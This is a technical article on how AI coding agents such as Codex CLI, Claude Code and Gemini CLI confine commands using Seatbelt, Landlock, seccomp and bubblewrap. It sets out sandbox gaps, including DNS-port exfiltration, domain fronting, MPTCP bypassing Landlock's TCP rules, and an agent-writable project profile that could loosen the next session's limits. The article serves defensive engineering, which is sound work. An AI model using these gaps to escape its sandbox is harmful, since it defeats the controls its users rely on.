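Google's description of the two restrictive profiles is too brief to show how they differ from the others, so a user who depends on one would have to read the profile file to find out. None of the six profiles blocks network access completely. One likely reason is that Gemini CLI can run its entire process under a profile, including the harness, which needs the network to reach the model. Google also offers a newer option that confines individual tool calls instead.

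The profiles are fixed files with parameters. Agent Safehouse's *Gemini CLI* (2026), a review of the source code, found that the harness fills in these parameters with the project directory, the temporary directory, the user's home and cache directories, and up to five additional workspace directories. The `permissive-proxied` profile comes closest to the `npm test` policy, if the proxy refuses every connection.

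A project can also supply its own profile, for example in a file named `.gemini/sandbox-macos-custom.sb`, according to Google's *Gemini CLI configuration*, so a team can share one set of limits. But the agent can normally write to the project's files, so unless the profile blocks writes to its own location, a command could loosen the rules for the next session.

### A closed network with one open port

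Many tasks need some internet access. An agent installing an npm package has to reach the npm registry, but doesn't need to reach unrelated servers. Seatbelt is poorly suited to distinguishing between them. In the network filters that Trail of Bits lists, the host is always `localhost`, meaning the same machine, or the wildcard `*`. Harnesses therefore use a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs, to control which servers the agent can reach, and use Seatbelt to block connections that bypass it.

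The rule that opens the route is a single line:

```
(allow network-outbound (remote ip "localhost:8877"))
```

This is the port that Agent Safehouse found Gemini CLI using for its proxy. Claude Code has a similar arrangement, in which the proxy runs outside the sandbox and variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` tell programs where to find it. When npm requests a package, it connects to the proxy and sends the name of the server it needs to reach. The kernel allows this connection because the port matches the one in the profile. If the server's name matches an allowed domain, the proxy opens the outside connection and passes the data back and forth.

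Hostile code can ignore `HTTPS_PROXY` and try to contact a server directly, but the kernel blocks the connection because no rule in the profile allows it. The variable only helps cooperative programs find the proxy.

Mistakes in this setup should leave the network closed. *zerobox-sandboxing 0.3.3* reads the proxy's address from the environment and opens only ports on the same machine. If it finds a proxy setting but no usable local port, it adds no rule for one. However, when a user allows local servers alongside the proxy, the package also permits connections to port 53 on any address so that programs can look up domain names. A hostile program could bypass the proxy by sending data to its own server on port 53.

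Neither Seatbelt nor an ordinary proxy checks the content of allowed traffic. By default, Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt connections, so it filters them by the server name that the program supplies. If the user allows `github.com`, a program can upload a private project's source code to an attacker's repository there. Anthropic also warns about domain fronting, in which a program gives the proxy the name of an allowed server and then, inside the encrypted connection, requests a different server hosted on the same infrastructure.

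### Mach services, Apple Events and devices

A rule about files and network connections would miss much of what a program can do on a Mac. macOS programs often get work done by sending messages to other processes through Mach, a message system in the kernel. To find a service, a program asks `launchd`, the system's service manager, for it by name. In the design that Watson describes, `launchd` then asks the kernel whether the caller's profile permits the lookup. A profile can grant access to one service like this:

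```
(allow mach-lookup
    (global-name "com.apple.system.opendirectoryd.libinfo"))
```

That service supplies information about user accounts. Codex's developers had to permit it and other services in September 2025 so that the build tool Bazel would start, according to a change recorded in *Agent IDE*, a fork of Codex. Another was a power-management service, which Chromium makes available to its graphics process but not to its renderers. Codex's developers guessed that Bazel needed it to respond when the computer sleeps or wakes.

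A profile can also control Apple Events, the messages one program sends another to request an action, such as opening a document. Trail of Bits lists further operations for the camera, the microphone, hardware drivers, user preferences and the generation of executable code at run time. Linux file rules don't include operations for any of these. A profile that starts with `(deny default)` also blocks kinds of access its author never considered, including new operations.

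This precision is easy to lose. Gas Town's sample profile for Node.js allows every Mach lookup and access to every hardware driver, which makes programs more likely to work but lets a command contact any service it can find. Even a narrow rule applies to a whole service. Watson describes a check when a program looks up the service, but not when it sends each later message, so the service itself has to reject dangerous requests. This matters most for services that can start programs or change files for their callers.

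### Commands that fail under Seatbelt

Anthropic's documentation lists a number of commands that work normally in a terminal but fail in Claude Code's sandbox on a Mac:

| Command | What happens | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| `gh`, `gcloud`, `terraform` | TLS verification may fail | Run the tool outside the sandbox |
| `git fetch`, `pull` or `push` over SSH | Fails even if the server is allowed | Switch the repository to HTTPS |
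| `open`, `osascript` | Error -600 | Permit Apple Events, or run outside |
| `pbcopy` | Text may not reach the clipboard | Use Claude Code's `/copy` |
| Most database drivers, plain `ssh` | "Operation not permitted", or a failed name lookup | Run outside the sandbox |
| A test that uses a server already running on the Mac | Can't connect | Allow local connections |
| `jest` with the file watcher Watchman | Hangs or fails | Run `jest --no-watchman` |

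The first row concerns programs written in Go. TLS encrypts secure web connections, and a program using it has to check the server's certificate before trusting the server. On a Mac, Go programs normally leave this check to the operating system, which does part of the work in a separate service. The profile therefore probably causes the failure by blocking access to that service. If so, the error looks like a network problem but comes from a missing Mach permission.

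Git over SSH fails on macOS for a different reason. Claude Code sends the connection through its proxy, but the tunnel can't authenticate to it. On Linux, Git over SSH works once the user allows the server. Switching to HTTPS solves the problem but requires other credentials, such as a personal access token.

Several of the remedies weaken the sandbox. If the user lets `gh` run outside it, the tool has the user's full access and stored login. Git's network commands can then reach any server, even ones outside the list of allowed domains. Permitting local connections opens every port on the machine, not only the one the test needs. Permitting Apple Events lets a command start other programs outside the sandbox. A user who applies the quickest fix to each failure can end up with the riskiest commands running unconfined.

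The symptoms also make it hard to find a narrower fix. In Trail of Bits' list of common failures, a blocked operation can abort the program, and a missing Mach permission can make it hang. A program may even report that an existing file doesn't exist. To investigate such cases, Codex users can use `codex sandbox macos`, which runs a program under Codex's sandbox and can log what Seatbelt refuses. Harnesses can also have bugs. Gas Town cites reports from Codex users that Seatbelt still blocked network access after they had turned it on in the settings.

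### The deprecation of sandbox-exec

Apple's manual page marks `sandbox-exec` as deprecated, which normally means developers should stop using it because it may be removed. Gas Town tested the command in March 2026 on macOS 15, although Apple had released macOS 26 the previous September. The command ran without warnings, blocked files and connections as instructed, and ran Node.js normally. OpenAI and Anthropic still document Seatbelt as the basis of their Mac sandboxes and mention no exception for newer releases. This suggests that Seatbelt still works on those releases, though testing each one would provide stronger evidence.

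Gas Town calls the deprecation cosmetic. Apple's own services depend on Seatbelt, and the system directories contain more than a hundred profiles for them. This is a good argument that Apple will keep the mechanism in the kernel, but it doesn't show that other developers will keep access to it. Apple could protect its own services with Seatbelt while refusing profiles written by anyone else. On the iPhone, Apple already stores its built-in profiles in compiled form as part of the system.

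Vendors rely on `sandbox-exec` mostly because they have no good substitute. Apple's supported option, the App Sandbox, applies to packaged and signed applications that declare their permissions in advance, so it can't confine an arbitrary command such as `npm test`. Apple's Endpoint Security framework requires special permission from Apple and is meant for products such as virus scanners. The other Mac sandboxing tools that Gas Town examined all use `sandbox-exec` underneath.

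The lack of documentation is a more immediate problem than removal. Deaconescu and colleagues judged Apple's information insufficient for security researchers, and much of what outsiders know comes from reverse-engineering compiled profiles. The list of operations also changes, from 88 in iOS 6 to 125 in iOS 9.3 by the same researchers' count. With `(deny default)`, a new operation starts out blocked, which is safe but can break a tool after a system update. An early Chrome profile that Watson reproduces marks individual rules with the version of Mac OS X that needed them. The code in *zerobox-sandboxing 0.3.3* even contains a guess, in a comment that describes one rule as "allegedly" more permissive than the simpler form.

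The consequences of a withdrawal would depend on how much Apple removed. *codex-core*, the developer notes for Codex's main component, lists `/usr/bin/sandbox-exec` as a required program. If Apple removed only that program, vendors could copy Chromium, whose processes call the underlying library themselves. Chromium's *Mac Sandbox V2 Design Doc* says the browser sends each helper process either a compiled profile or the profile's text and parameters. With a modest amount of work, vendors could have a coding agent's harness start a small helper that applies the profile to itself and then loads the requested command.

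If Apple also closed the library to outside developers, a harness would have no comparable way to confine individual commands on a Mac. Gemini CLI can already use containers instead, but containers on a Mac normally run Linux inside a virtual machine, so they can't run Apple's compilers and developer tools. Someone building an iPhone app would need a macOS virtual machine or have to work without a sandbox. Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed by default when its sandbox can't start. If the user or an administrator has set `sandbox.failIfUnavailable`, it exits instead.

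## Landlock and seccomp in Codex CLI's first Linux sandbox

Linux has no single counterpart to Seatbelt, so Codex CLI's developers built their first Linux sandbox from two kernel features. Landlock limited where a command could write, and a seccomp filter blocked network access. Both work without administrator rights and also apply to child processes, so they could enforce the whole `npm test` policy. But Landlock rules can only grant access, which makes it awkward to keep one directory read-only inside a writable workspace. In March 2026, Codex changed its default to bubblewrap, a program that starts a command with its own view of the file system.

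### From a ruleset to a running command

Landlock lets an ordinary process give up rights it already has. Its checks sit deep in the kernel, as Seatbelt's do. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, the kernel's documentation for the feature, sets out the calls a program makes to confine itself. Adapted to the file rules of the `npm test` policy and shortened, they look like this:

```
attr.handled_access_fs = READ | WRITE;
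rules = landlock_create_ruleset(&attr, sizeof(attr), 0);

allow(rules, "/", READ);
allow(rules, "/dev/null", WRITE_FILE);
allow(rules, "/home/sam/work/app", READ | WRITE);
allow(rules, "/tmp/npm-test", READ | WRITE);

prctl(PR_SET_NO_NEW_PRIVS, 1, 0, 0, 0);
landlock_restrict_self(rules, 0);
execvp("npm", arguments);
```

`READ` stands for the rights to read files, list directories and execute programs. `WRITE` stands for about a dozen rights to change, create, delete and move files. `allow` is short for a few lines that open a path and pass it to the `landlock_add_rule` system call.

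1. The program creates an empty ruleset and lists the rights it will control. The kernel denies each of these unless a rule grants it.
2. Each `allow` line grants some rights over a file, or over a directory and everything beneath it.
3. The call to `prctl` sets `no_new_privs`, which stops the process from gaining rights by starting another program.
4. `landlock_restrict_self` applies the ruleset to the calling thread. No system call can lift it afterwards, and a later ruleset can only add limits.
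5. `execvp` replaces the program with npm. The limits stay in place, and every process npm starts inherits them.

A real program also has to check the result of each call. If the fourth step failed and the program continued, npm would run unconfined.

The third step sets `no_new_privs` because programs such as `sudo` run with administrator rights no matter who starts them. Without this setting, a sandboxed command could start such a program under limits the program wasn't written to handle. For example, a hostile seccomp filter could intercept the call by which the program drops its administrator rights and report success without doing anything, and the program would then continue as administrator. Landlock and seccomp therefore both require `no_new_privs` from ordinary processes. Child processes inherit the setting and can't clear it, so `sudo` fails inside the sandbox even if the user knows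 the password.

Rights that the ruleset doesn't list stay available, unlike in a Seatbelt profile that begins with `(deny default)`. Salaün's reason is that a system update should never make an existing sandbox stricter and break an application. As a result, a harness gains no extra protection from a newer kernel until its developers add the new rights to their list.

### How rules combine

To decide whether to allow an access, the kernel walks up from the file to the root directory and adds together the rights granted by the rules along the way. When jest writes `/home/sam/work/app/coverage/index.html`, no rule mentions `coverage`, but the rule for `app` grants writing, so the write succeeds. A write to `/home/sam/.zshrc` fails with "Permission denied" because the only rule on the way up is the one for `/`, which grants reading but not writing. The order of the rules makes no difference,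 unlike in a Seatbelt profile.

A process can apply a second ruleset on top of the first. Each ruleset then forms a separate layer, and an access needs the permission of every layer:

```
rights over a file = intersection, over all layers, of
                       (union of the rights granted by
                        that layer's rules on the file's path)
```

For example, if jest applied a second ruleset to itself that allowed writing only in `coverage`, its workers could no longer write to `/tmp/npm-test`. If that second ruleset allowed writing in the whole home directory, `~/.zshrc` would still be closed, because the first ruleset doesn't allow writing there. This makes it safe to let any program add rulesets. A thread can have at most 16 layers of rulesets, which could be a problem for a harness whose commands start other programs that sandbox themselves.

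The rights over a file depend on its location, so moving or linking the file could change them. A hostile test might try to hard-link `~/.zshrc` into the workspace, giving the same file a second name there, and then write to it through that name. Landlock blocks any move or link that would give a file more rights in its new directory than it had in the old one. Even a harmless move between directories requires a separate right, which every ruleset denies unless a rule grants it.

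Even without a rule against it, a sandboxed process can't attach a debugger to a process with fewer restrictions. Otherwise, a malicious dependency could try to take control of the harness, which runs unsandboxed under the same user ID.

### Landlock's versions and gaps

A program can query the kernel to find out which version of Landlock it supports. The kernel returns a single number, the application binary interface (ABI) version, which has risen from 1 to 11 in released kernels.

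| ABI | Linux | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | Control over reading, writing, executing, creating and deleting files |
| 2 | 5.19 | Rules that permit moves and links between directories, which version 1 always refuses |
| 3 | 6.2 | Control over truncating files |
| 4 | 6.7 | Control over TCP connections and listening, by port number |
| 5 | 6.10 | Control over device commands (`ioctl`) |
| 6 | 6.12 | Control over signals, and over connections to Unix sockets that have no file path |
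| 7 | 6.15 | Settings for logging refusals |
| 8 | 7.0 | A ruleset can cover all threads of a process at once |
| 9 | 7.1 | Control over connections to Unix sockets that have a file path |
| 10 | 7.2 | Control over UDP, by port number, and a way to mute chosen log entries |
| 11 | 7.3 | `no_new_privs` takes effect only if the ruleset does |
| 12 | probably 7.4 | Control over namespaces and over separate administrator rights |

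Linux 7.3 came out on 18 October 2026, according to *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). Salaün's documentation from that month already covers version 12. Linux 7.4 was still in testing on 8 November, when Torvalds announced its second test release in *Linux 7.4-rc2* (2026).

The ninth version of Landlock can restrict connections to Unix sockets that have a file path. Processes on one machine use these sockets to communicate, and many background services listen on them. Before Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.1-rc1*, submitted this control, a coding agent's command confined by Landlock alone could connect to such a socket even where the rules forbade it to write files.

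No version of Landlock can restrict certain other operations on files. Salaün lists `fcntl`, which adjusts open files, and the system calls for changing directory, looking up a file's metadata, testing access, locking, and changing a file's permissions (`chmod`), owner, extended attributes or timestamps. `chmod` is probably the most useful of these to an attacker. Under the `npm test` policy, a malicious dependency can't write to the user's SSH key, but it can make the key readable by everyone with an account on the machine. It could also remove the user's own permission to read a document. On a Mac, a profile that doesn't grant `file-write*` outside the workspace blocks such changes too.

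As on macOS, a process can still use files it opened before the limits took effect. Once a ruleset controls any file access, the process can't mount file systems, so tools that build containers may fail.

### What a seccomp filter can check

With seccomp, a process gives the kernel a small program called a filter, which the kernel runs before every system call from that process and its descendants. The filter receives the call's number, the type of processor, the process's current position in its code and up to six arguments as plain numbers. Depending on what the filter returns, the kernel carries out the call, fails it with a chosen error, kills the process or, as in Sandlock, passes the call to a supervisor.

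Suppose a test tries to contact a server on the internet. It first has to ask the kernel for a socket, one end of a connection, with `socket(AF_INET, SOCK_STREAM, 0)`. On an ordinary 64-bit PC, the main part of the record is:

```
processor     x86-64
call          41    (socket)
argument 0    2     (AF_INET, the internet)
argument 1    1     (SOCK_STREAM, a continuous connection)
argument 2    0     (the default protocol, TCP)
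```

A filter that permits only Unix sockets could handle it like this:

```
if the processor type is not x86-64:   kill the process
if the call is 41:
    if argument 0 is 1 (AF_UNIX):      allow
    otherwise:                         fail with EPERM
```

Argument 0 is 2, so the call fails with "Operation not permitted", and the test has no socket to connect with. The filter checks the processor type first because call numbers depend on it. The same kernel can usually run 32-bit programs, for which call 41 is `dup`, which harmlessly duplicates a file handle.

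An attempt to open `~/.zshrc` for writing produces a less helpful record:

```
call          257   (openat)
argument 0    -100  (start from the current directory)
argument 1    0x7ffd3c1a2b40
argument 2    1     (open for writing)
```

Argument 1 is a pointer to the path in the program's memory, and the filter can't follow pointers. Even if it could, reading the path at this point would be unsafe because of the same race that led Apple to reject checks on system calls as they enter the kernel. The filter could refuse every attempt to open a file for writing, but that would also block the coverage report. The `npm test` policy's file rules differ by directory, so seccomp can't enforce them.

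The same limit affects some calls that don't involve paths. `clone3`, which creates processes, takes its options from a structure in memory. According to *[PATCH v3 00/12] Landlock*, the proposal that led to Landlock's control over namespaces, a filter can't read those options. The filter therefore can't distinguish an ordinary new process from one that requests a namespace, a private view of a resource such as the network. It has to either allow all `clone3` calls or refuse them all.

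Another gap comes from io_uring, an interface that lets a program submit requests through memory it shares with the kernel. A program can use it to open and connect a socket without making the usual system calls, so a seccomp filter meant to block network access has to block io_uring too. Landlock's checks still apply to requests made through io_uring.

### How Codex combined them

For its normal mode, Codex built a Landlock ruleset much like the one for `npm test`. It let commands read everywhere and write in the workspace, the temporary directories and `/dev/null`. Codex's seccomp filter blocked the creation of new sockets other than Unix sockets. It also blocked calls to connect or listen on all sockets, so a command couldn't use a Unix socket to contact a service on the machine. Programs could still create a connected pair of Unix sockets to communicate with their own child processes.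 Codex's developers allowed one system call for receiving data because `cargo clippy`, a Rust code checker, relies on it for this communication.

If a malicious dependency ran during `npm test`, Landlock would block its write to `~/.zshrc`, and the seccomp filter would stop it from opening an internet socket to send out the SSH key. The filter blocks these sockets even for connections within the same machine, so tests that start their own server also fail.

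Codex couldn't have safely used Landlock to restrict network access as well. Landlock's first network controls, added in Salaün (2023), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock updates for v6.7*, covered only TCP. A hostile program could still send data over UDP, for instance disguised as domain name lookups. Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.2-rc1* added UDP controls more than a year after Codex CLI appeared.

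Even on a current kernel, a command can get around Landlock's TCP rules by using MPTCP, an extension of TCP that can spread one connection over several networks. The rules deliberately don't cover MPTCP, and an MPTCP socket can still reach an ordinary server because the connection falls back to plain TCP if either side doesn't support the extension. The seccomp filter doesn't have this problem because it blocks all internet sockets, whatever their protocol.

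### The helper program

Because these limits are permanent, Codex's harness starts a small helper, `codex-linux-sandbox`, for each command rather than applying the limits to itself. The helper receives the policy and the command, applies the limits to itself, and then replaces itself with the command.

A helper also avoids a problem with threads. Before Linux 7.0, a Landlock ruleset covered only the thread that applied it and that thread's later children. If a multithreaded harness had applied the ruleset itself, its other threads would have stayed unconfined. Salaün's *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.0-rc1* (2026) extended Landlock to whole processes, but a single-threaded helper also works on older kernels.

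According to the helper's developer notes, *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026), the version of Codex CLI distributed through Node.js includes the helper as a separate program, and the main Codex program also acts as the helper when it is started under the name `codex-linux-sandbox`.

Failures can be hard to diagnose. When Landlock refuses a write, the program receives the same "Permission denied" error as when the file belongs to another user. Since Landlock version 7, the kernel can log such refusals, but by default it logs only those of the program that applied the ruleset. In Codex's case that program is the helper, which npm has already replaced by the time a write is refused. A setting extends the log to programs started later, but Salaün recommends it only when all of them should be able to comply with the rules.

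### Older kernels

A harness has to run on whatever kernel its user has. According to Curiosity's *ABI versions*, documentation for a library that gives C# programs access to Landlock, a program can require a minimum ABI version, accept less protection or refuse to start. Salaün recommends accepting less protection, an approach he calls "best effort". The program checks the kernel's ABI version, drops the rights that the kernel doesn't support, and applies the rest.

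Codex did this too, asking for the file rights up to version 5 and accepting whatever the kernel offered. Ubuntu 22.04, for example, originally came with Linux 5.15, which has only version 1. On that kernel the same Codex policy had two different effects:

- Landlock couldn't control truncation. A hostile test couldn't write new text into `~/.zshrc`, but it could empty the file.
- Landlock refused every move from one directory to another, even inside the workspace. A build that prepared its output in one folder and then moved it to another would fail, unless it fell back to copying.

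The older kernel therefore made the sandbox both weaker and more obstructive, and the policy the user had selected reflected neither change.

Some kernels don't enforce Landlock at all because they were built or configured without it. Salaün's sample code then prints a message and continues without protection. That is reasonable for a program that uses Landlock as an extra defence against its own bugs, but it would be a poor choice for a harness, whose user may have stopped reading permission prompts because of the sandbox. Codex returned an error in this case and didn't run the command, but it did run commands when the kernel could enforce only some of the restrictions it requested.

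### Read-only directories in a writable workspace

Codex keeps `.git` and `.codex` in the workspace read-only, because programs outside the sandbox act on files in them. Someone might try to express this in Landlock with two rules:

```
allow(rules, "/home/sam/work/app", READ | WRITE);
allow(rules, "/home/sam/work/app/.git", READ);
```

The second line has no effect. As the kernel walks up from `.git/config`, it finds the right to read at `.git` and the right to write at `app`, and combines them. A second layer doesn't help either, because it would have to allow writing everywhere in the workspace except `.git`, and a ruleset can't contain exceptions. The Seatbelt code in *zerobox-sandboxing 0.3.3* makes this exception with a single `require-not` condition.

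The remaining option is to leave out the rule for `app` and grant writing separately to `src`, `test`, `package.json` and everything else in the project except `.git`. Commands could then edit existing files but couldn't create anything directly in `app`. The right to create files can't be granted on `app` alone, because it also applies to all the directories below, including `.git`. Without it, Jest couldn't create its `coverage` directory on the first run. Many programs also save a file by writing a new copy and moving it over the old one, which would fail for `package.json`.

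Salaün advises developers to attach rights as far down the directory tree as possible, for instance by making `~/doc` readable and `~/tmp` writable instead of granting access to their common parent. This suits a program whose author decides where its data goes, but in a software project the files an agent must edit sit beside the ones it must leave alone. Likewise, a rule that allows reading the whole disk can't exclude `~/.ssh`.

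Codex's developers first added read-only mounts to Landlock to protect paths such as `.git`. By February 2026, *codex-linux-sandbox* described this older design as "Landlock + mount protections". A read-only mount covers `.git` with a second view of it, through which nobody can write. A process needs administrator-like rights to create one, and an ordinary user can get those only inside a namespace. The process must also create the mount before Landlock takes effect, because Landlock forbids mounting. Once Codex relied on namespaces for its protected paths, it lost one of Landlock's main advantages, which was working without them. Bubblewrap routinely creates such mounts.

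According to the change history of *codex-linux-sandbox*, OpenAI added support for bubblewrap alongside the older design on 4 February 2026 and made it the default on 11 March. The change reached users in version 0.115.0. The developers gave no reason in its summary, but the conditions for using the old design suggest that the reason was protected paths. A user can return to Landlock by setting `use_legacy_landlock = true`, but Codex uses it only if the older form of the policy can express exactly the same limits. If the policy has a read-only or unreadable directory inside a writable one, Codex stays with bubblewrap, so the setting can't silently remove that protection.

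Landlock and seccomp needed only the kernel, but with bubblewrap, Codex depends on a separate program and on the system letting ordinary users create namespaces. On some Ubuntu machines, commands began to fail after version 0.115.0, and OpenAI traced this to a security rule that allowed the system's own copy of bubblewrap but not the one supplied with Codex. OpenAI now tells Linux users to install bubblewrap through their package manager before they start. Codex's helper still sets `no_new_privs` and installs the seccomp network filter for commands that run under bubblewrap.

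## Bubblewrap and user namespaces on Linux

Bubblewrap is a small Linux program, run as `bwrap`, that starts another program with a restricted view of the machine. Codex CLI and Claude Code both build their Linux sandboxes on it. Unlike Landlock, it can easily keep `.git` read-only inside a writable workspace. But it only works if ordinary users can create user namespaces, which Ubuntu restricts because attackers use them to reach kernel bugs.

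### Four kinds of namespace

Processes on a Linux machine normally share one arrangement of mounted file systems, one set of process numbers and one set of network interfaces. A namespace gives a process and its descendants a private version of one such resource. Four kinds matter here:

- A mount namespace has its own table of which directory or disk appears at which path. Changes to the table don't affect processes outside.
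- A process (PID) namespace has its own process numbers. Processes inside can't see or signal those outside.
- A network namespace has its own network interfaces. A new one has only a loopback interface, which connects processes inside the namespace to each other.
- A user namespace has its own user IDs and its own set of administrator rights.

Creating any of the first three namespaces requires administrator rights. Otherwise, a user could put a forged password file at `/etc/passwd` in a private mount namespace and then run `sudo`, which would treat it as genuine.

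Creating most kinds of namespace requires a capability, one of the separate rights that make up administrator power on Linux. Since Linux 3.8, however, any ordinary process can create a user namespace, according to the Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)*. The process then holds every capability within that namespace, so it can create the other kinds too. The kernel records which user namespace owns each of these other namespaces, and it checks privileged operations against the process's capabilities in the owner. The process can therefore rearrange the mounts in a mount namespace it creates, but not the host's.

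These rights don't extend to resources that belong to no namespace, so the process can't set the system clock, load a kernel module or mount a disk. It can mount an existing directory at another path, and it can also mount a few virtual file systems such as `/proc`. The process doesn't gain access to more files. Even if it appears as user 0, the administrator, inside the namespace, the kernel translates that ID back to the developer's own before checking a file's permissions.

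Bubblewrap needs these rights only to set up the sandbox. By default, it drops them all before it starts the requested command.

### The npm test policy as a bwrap command

According to its README, Bubblewrap is not a ready-made sandbox, and the protection it provides depends entirely on the arguments passed to it. The following script implements the `npm test` policy and also protects `.git`. The arguments are in a Bash array so that each can have a comment.

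```
app=/home/sam/work/app
limits=(
  --unshare-user       # gain the right to create the others
  --unshare-pid        # hide all other processes
  --unshare-net        # no network beyond a private loopback

  --ro-bind / /                        # show everything, read-only
  --bind "$app" "$app"                 # open the workspace
  --bind /tmp/npm-test /tmp/npm-test   # open the temporary directory
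  --ro-bind "$app/.git" "$app/.git"    # close the protected path
  --dev /dev           # basic devices such as /dev/null
  --proc /proc         # details of this sandbox's processes only

  --new-session        # detach from the user's terminal
  --die-with-parent    # stop when the harness stops
)
TMPDIR=/tmp/npm-test bwrap "${limits[@]}" --chdir "$app" npm test
```

The main tool is the bind mount, which makes an existing directory appear at a chosen path. Each mount can be set separately to read-only or writable. Each bind option takes a source path on the host and a destination path in the sandbox, and here the two are always the same.

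Jest writes its coverage report to the real project directory through the writable mount. A malicious dependency that tries to change `~/.zshrc` or `.git/config` gets the error "Read-only file system". The read-only mount also stops it from changing the SSH key's permissions, which Landlock can't prevent. The dependency can still read the key, but it can't send it to a server because the sandbox has no route to the internet. A read-only mount doesn't prevent connections to Unix sockets, so access to local services needs separate limits.

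According to the Arch Linux manual page *bwrap*, `bwrap` applies file options in the order given. If `--ro-bind / /` came last, it would cover the writable mounts and leave the whole workspace read-only. Codex sorts its entries so that longer, more specific paths come later. If `/repo` is writable, `/repo/a` is unreadable and `/repo/a/b` is writable again, each later mount covers part of the previous one, so all three settings take effect.

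Without `--new-session`, a sandboxed program could insert characters into the terminal's input as if the user had typed them, and a shell outside the sandbox might run them. Bubblewrap had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2017-5226. An alternative to `--new-session` is a seccomp filter that blocks the terminal request used to insert the characters.

The command starts without capabilities, but it could create another user namespace and get a new set there. Those capabilities wouldn't let it remove the inherited mounts or make them writable, but they would let it reach kernel code that ordinary processes can't. With `--disable-userns`, Bubblewrap prevents this by setting the limit on user namespaces to one and then moving the command into a nested namespace, from which the command can't raise the limit.

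Unlike Codex's Landlock rules, Bubblewrap's mounts behave much the same on old and new kernels. A read-only mount blocks every kind of write, and commands can move files within the workspace normally.

### Starting from an empty file system

`bwrap` actually starts with an empty file system held in memory, and `--ro-bind / /` fills it with everything on the host. A stricter sandbox leaves out that line and adds only the directories the command needs. The file options then look like this:

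```
--ro-bind /usr /usr
--symlink usr/bin /bin
--symlink usr/lib /lib
--symlink usr/lib64 /lib64
--ro-bind /etc /etc
--bind "$app" "$app"
--ro-bind "$app/.git" "$app/.git"
--bind /tmp/npm-test /tmp/npm-test
--dev /dev
--proc /proc
--remount-ro /
```

Bubblewrap creates the missing parent directories, so `/home/sam` exists but contains only `work`. A program looking for the SSH key gets a "no such file" error, as it would under OpenBSD's `unveil`.

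The last line makes the in-memory file system read-only once `bwrap` has finished creating directories in it. Without that line, a write to `~/.zshrc` would appear to succeed, but the new file would vanish when the sandbox closed. This wouldn't harm the host, but it would confuse a user whose tool had reported saving the file.

The strict form fails when someone forgets to include a path that a command needs. If the developer installed Node.js with a version manager that keeps it in the home directory, `npm` is missing from this sandbox. The developer's npm settings, which may specify a private package registry, are also missing. A compromise is to mount the host's whole filesystem read-only, cover the home directory with an empty one using `--tmpfs /home/sam`, and bind the workspace and a few needed directories back in.

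### Denials on files that do not exist

A mount needs an existing path to cover, so `bwrap` can't bind `.codex` read-only if the workspace has no such directory. A command could then create the directory and fill it with settings for Codex to load later. This is less of a problem with Seatbelt because its rules match paths whether or not a file exists there yet.

When part of a protected path doesn't exist, Codex mounts `/dev/null` on the first missing part. For example, if it has to protect `.codex/config.toml` and `.codex` is missing, it mounts `/dev/null` at `.codex`, so the command can't create a directory with that name. Codex does the same when part of a protected path is a symbolic link, because a command could otherwise point the link somewhere else.

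According to Anthropic, Claude Code creates an empty, read-only placeholder file while the command runs and removes it afterwards. If something kills the session before this cleanup, the placeholder stays behind. Later sessions mount it read-only again, so Claude Code can't save the user's choice of "Yes, and don't ask again". `claude doctor` finds leftover placeholders, but the user has to delete them by hand.

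Files called `HEAD`, `objects` and `refs` at the top of the workspace could make Git treat it as a repository without a working copy and use settings that a command had planted. On Linux, Claude Code deletes any of these files that appear while a sandboxed command is running. Deletion is weaker protection than a mount, because the file exists until Claude Code removes it.

*bubblewrap 0.12.0 fixes writes outside sandbox* (McVittie, 2026) describes a flaw in how all earlier versions create files during sandbox setup. If an attacker controlled part of the directory tree in which `bwrap` created a file, a symbolic link there could redirect the new file to another place on the host. The file would belong to the user who started `bwrap`, so the attacker wouldn't gain administrator rights. McVittie lists Flatpak, a system for distributing Linux applications, as affected. He doesn't mention coding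 agents, but a harness that sets up a new sandbox for every command could be exposed in the same way, because one command can leave a link in the workspace that the next setup follows.

### Wildcards

A developer may want to hide every file that matches `**/*.env`, since such files often hold passwords. Seatbelt can check a pattern each time a program opens a file, but a mount applies to only one path, so Codex has to find the matching files before it starts the command and mount something over each one.

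Codex normally uses ripgrep to search files, including hidden files and those that Git ignores, and uses a built-in search if ripgrep isn't installed. If ripgrep fails for another reason, Codex doesn't start the command. *codex-linux-sandbox* describes a test in which a command tries to read such a file and the developers check that its contents don't reach the model.

The search finds only files that exist when it runs. If an agent starts a development server and the user saves a new `.env` file in the project an hour later, the server can read that file. Users can limit the depth of the search with `glob_scan_max_depth`, presumably to save time in large projects, but any matching file below that depth remains readable.

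### Reaching a proxy from an isolated network

With `--unshare-net`, the command can't reach the internet or the harness's proxy. The proxy listens on the host's `localhost`, and the command has its own `localhost`.

The two sides can still meet through a Unix socket with a file path. Whether a process can reach such a socket depends on the files it can see, not on its network namespace. Codex connects the two sides with a pair of relays:

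```
npm
 └─ localhost port inside the sandbox
     └─ relay ── Unix socket ── relay outside the sandbox
                                 └─ proxy ── registry.npmjs.org
```

npm sees an ordinary proxy on a local port. Once the bridge is running, Codex adds a seccomp filter that stops the command from creating Unix sockets of its own, so it can't contact other services by the same kind of route. Claude Code uses `socat`, a general-purpose relay program, for the same job.

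A program that ignores the `HTTPS_PROXY` variable fails with an error such as "Network is unreachable" because the sandbox has no outside network interface. The harness therefore doesn't need a list of blocked protocols. Anthropic notes that UDP, HTTP/3 and `ping` can't leave the sandbox. The lack of an outside interface also closes the gap that MPTCP leaves in Landlock's network rules.

The private loopback suits test suites because, under Claude Code on Linux, a test can start a server and connect to it but can't reach anything else on the developer's machine. A test that needs a database already running on the host fails, and the setting that permits local connections on macOS has no effect on Linux. Under Codex's default settings, even a test that starts its own server probably fails because of the seccomp filter.

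### Why Ubuntu restricts user namespaces

A user namespace lets an ordinary process use kernel code normally reserved for administrators, such as the code for mounting file systems and configuring networks. The process has these rights only inside the namespace, but the code runs in the kernel that the whole machine shares, so a bug in that code can give an attacker control of the machine. Loutfi (2023), in *Restricted unprivileged user namespaces are coming to Ubuntu 23.10*, points out that this is true even if the namespaces themselves have no bugs. Loutfi cites a Google report in which 44% of the exploits needed unprivileged user namespaces. This shows how useful the feature is to attackers, though restricting it wouldn't necessarily stop 44% of them, since some would find another route.

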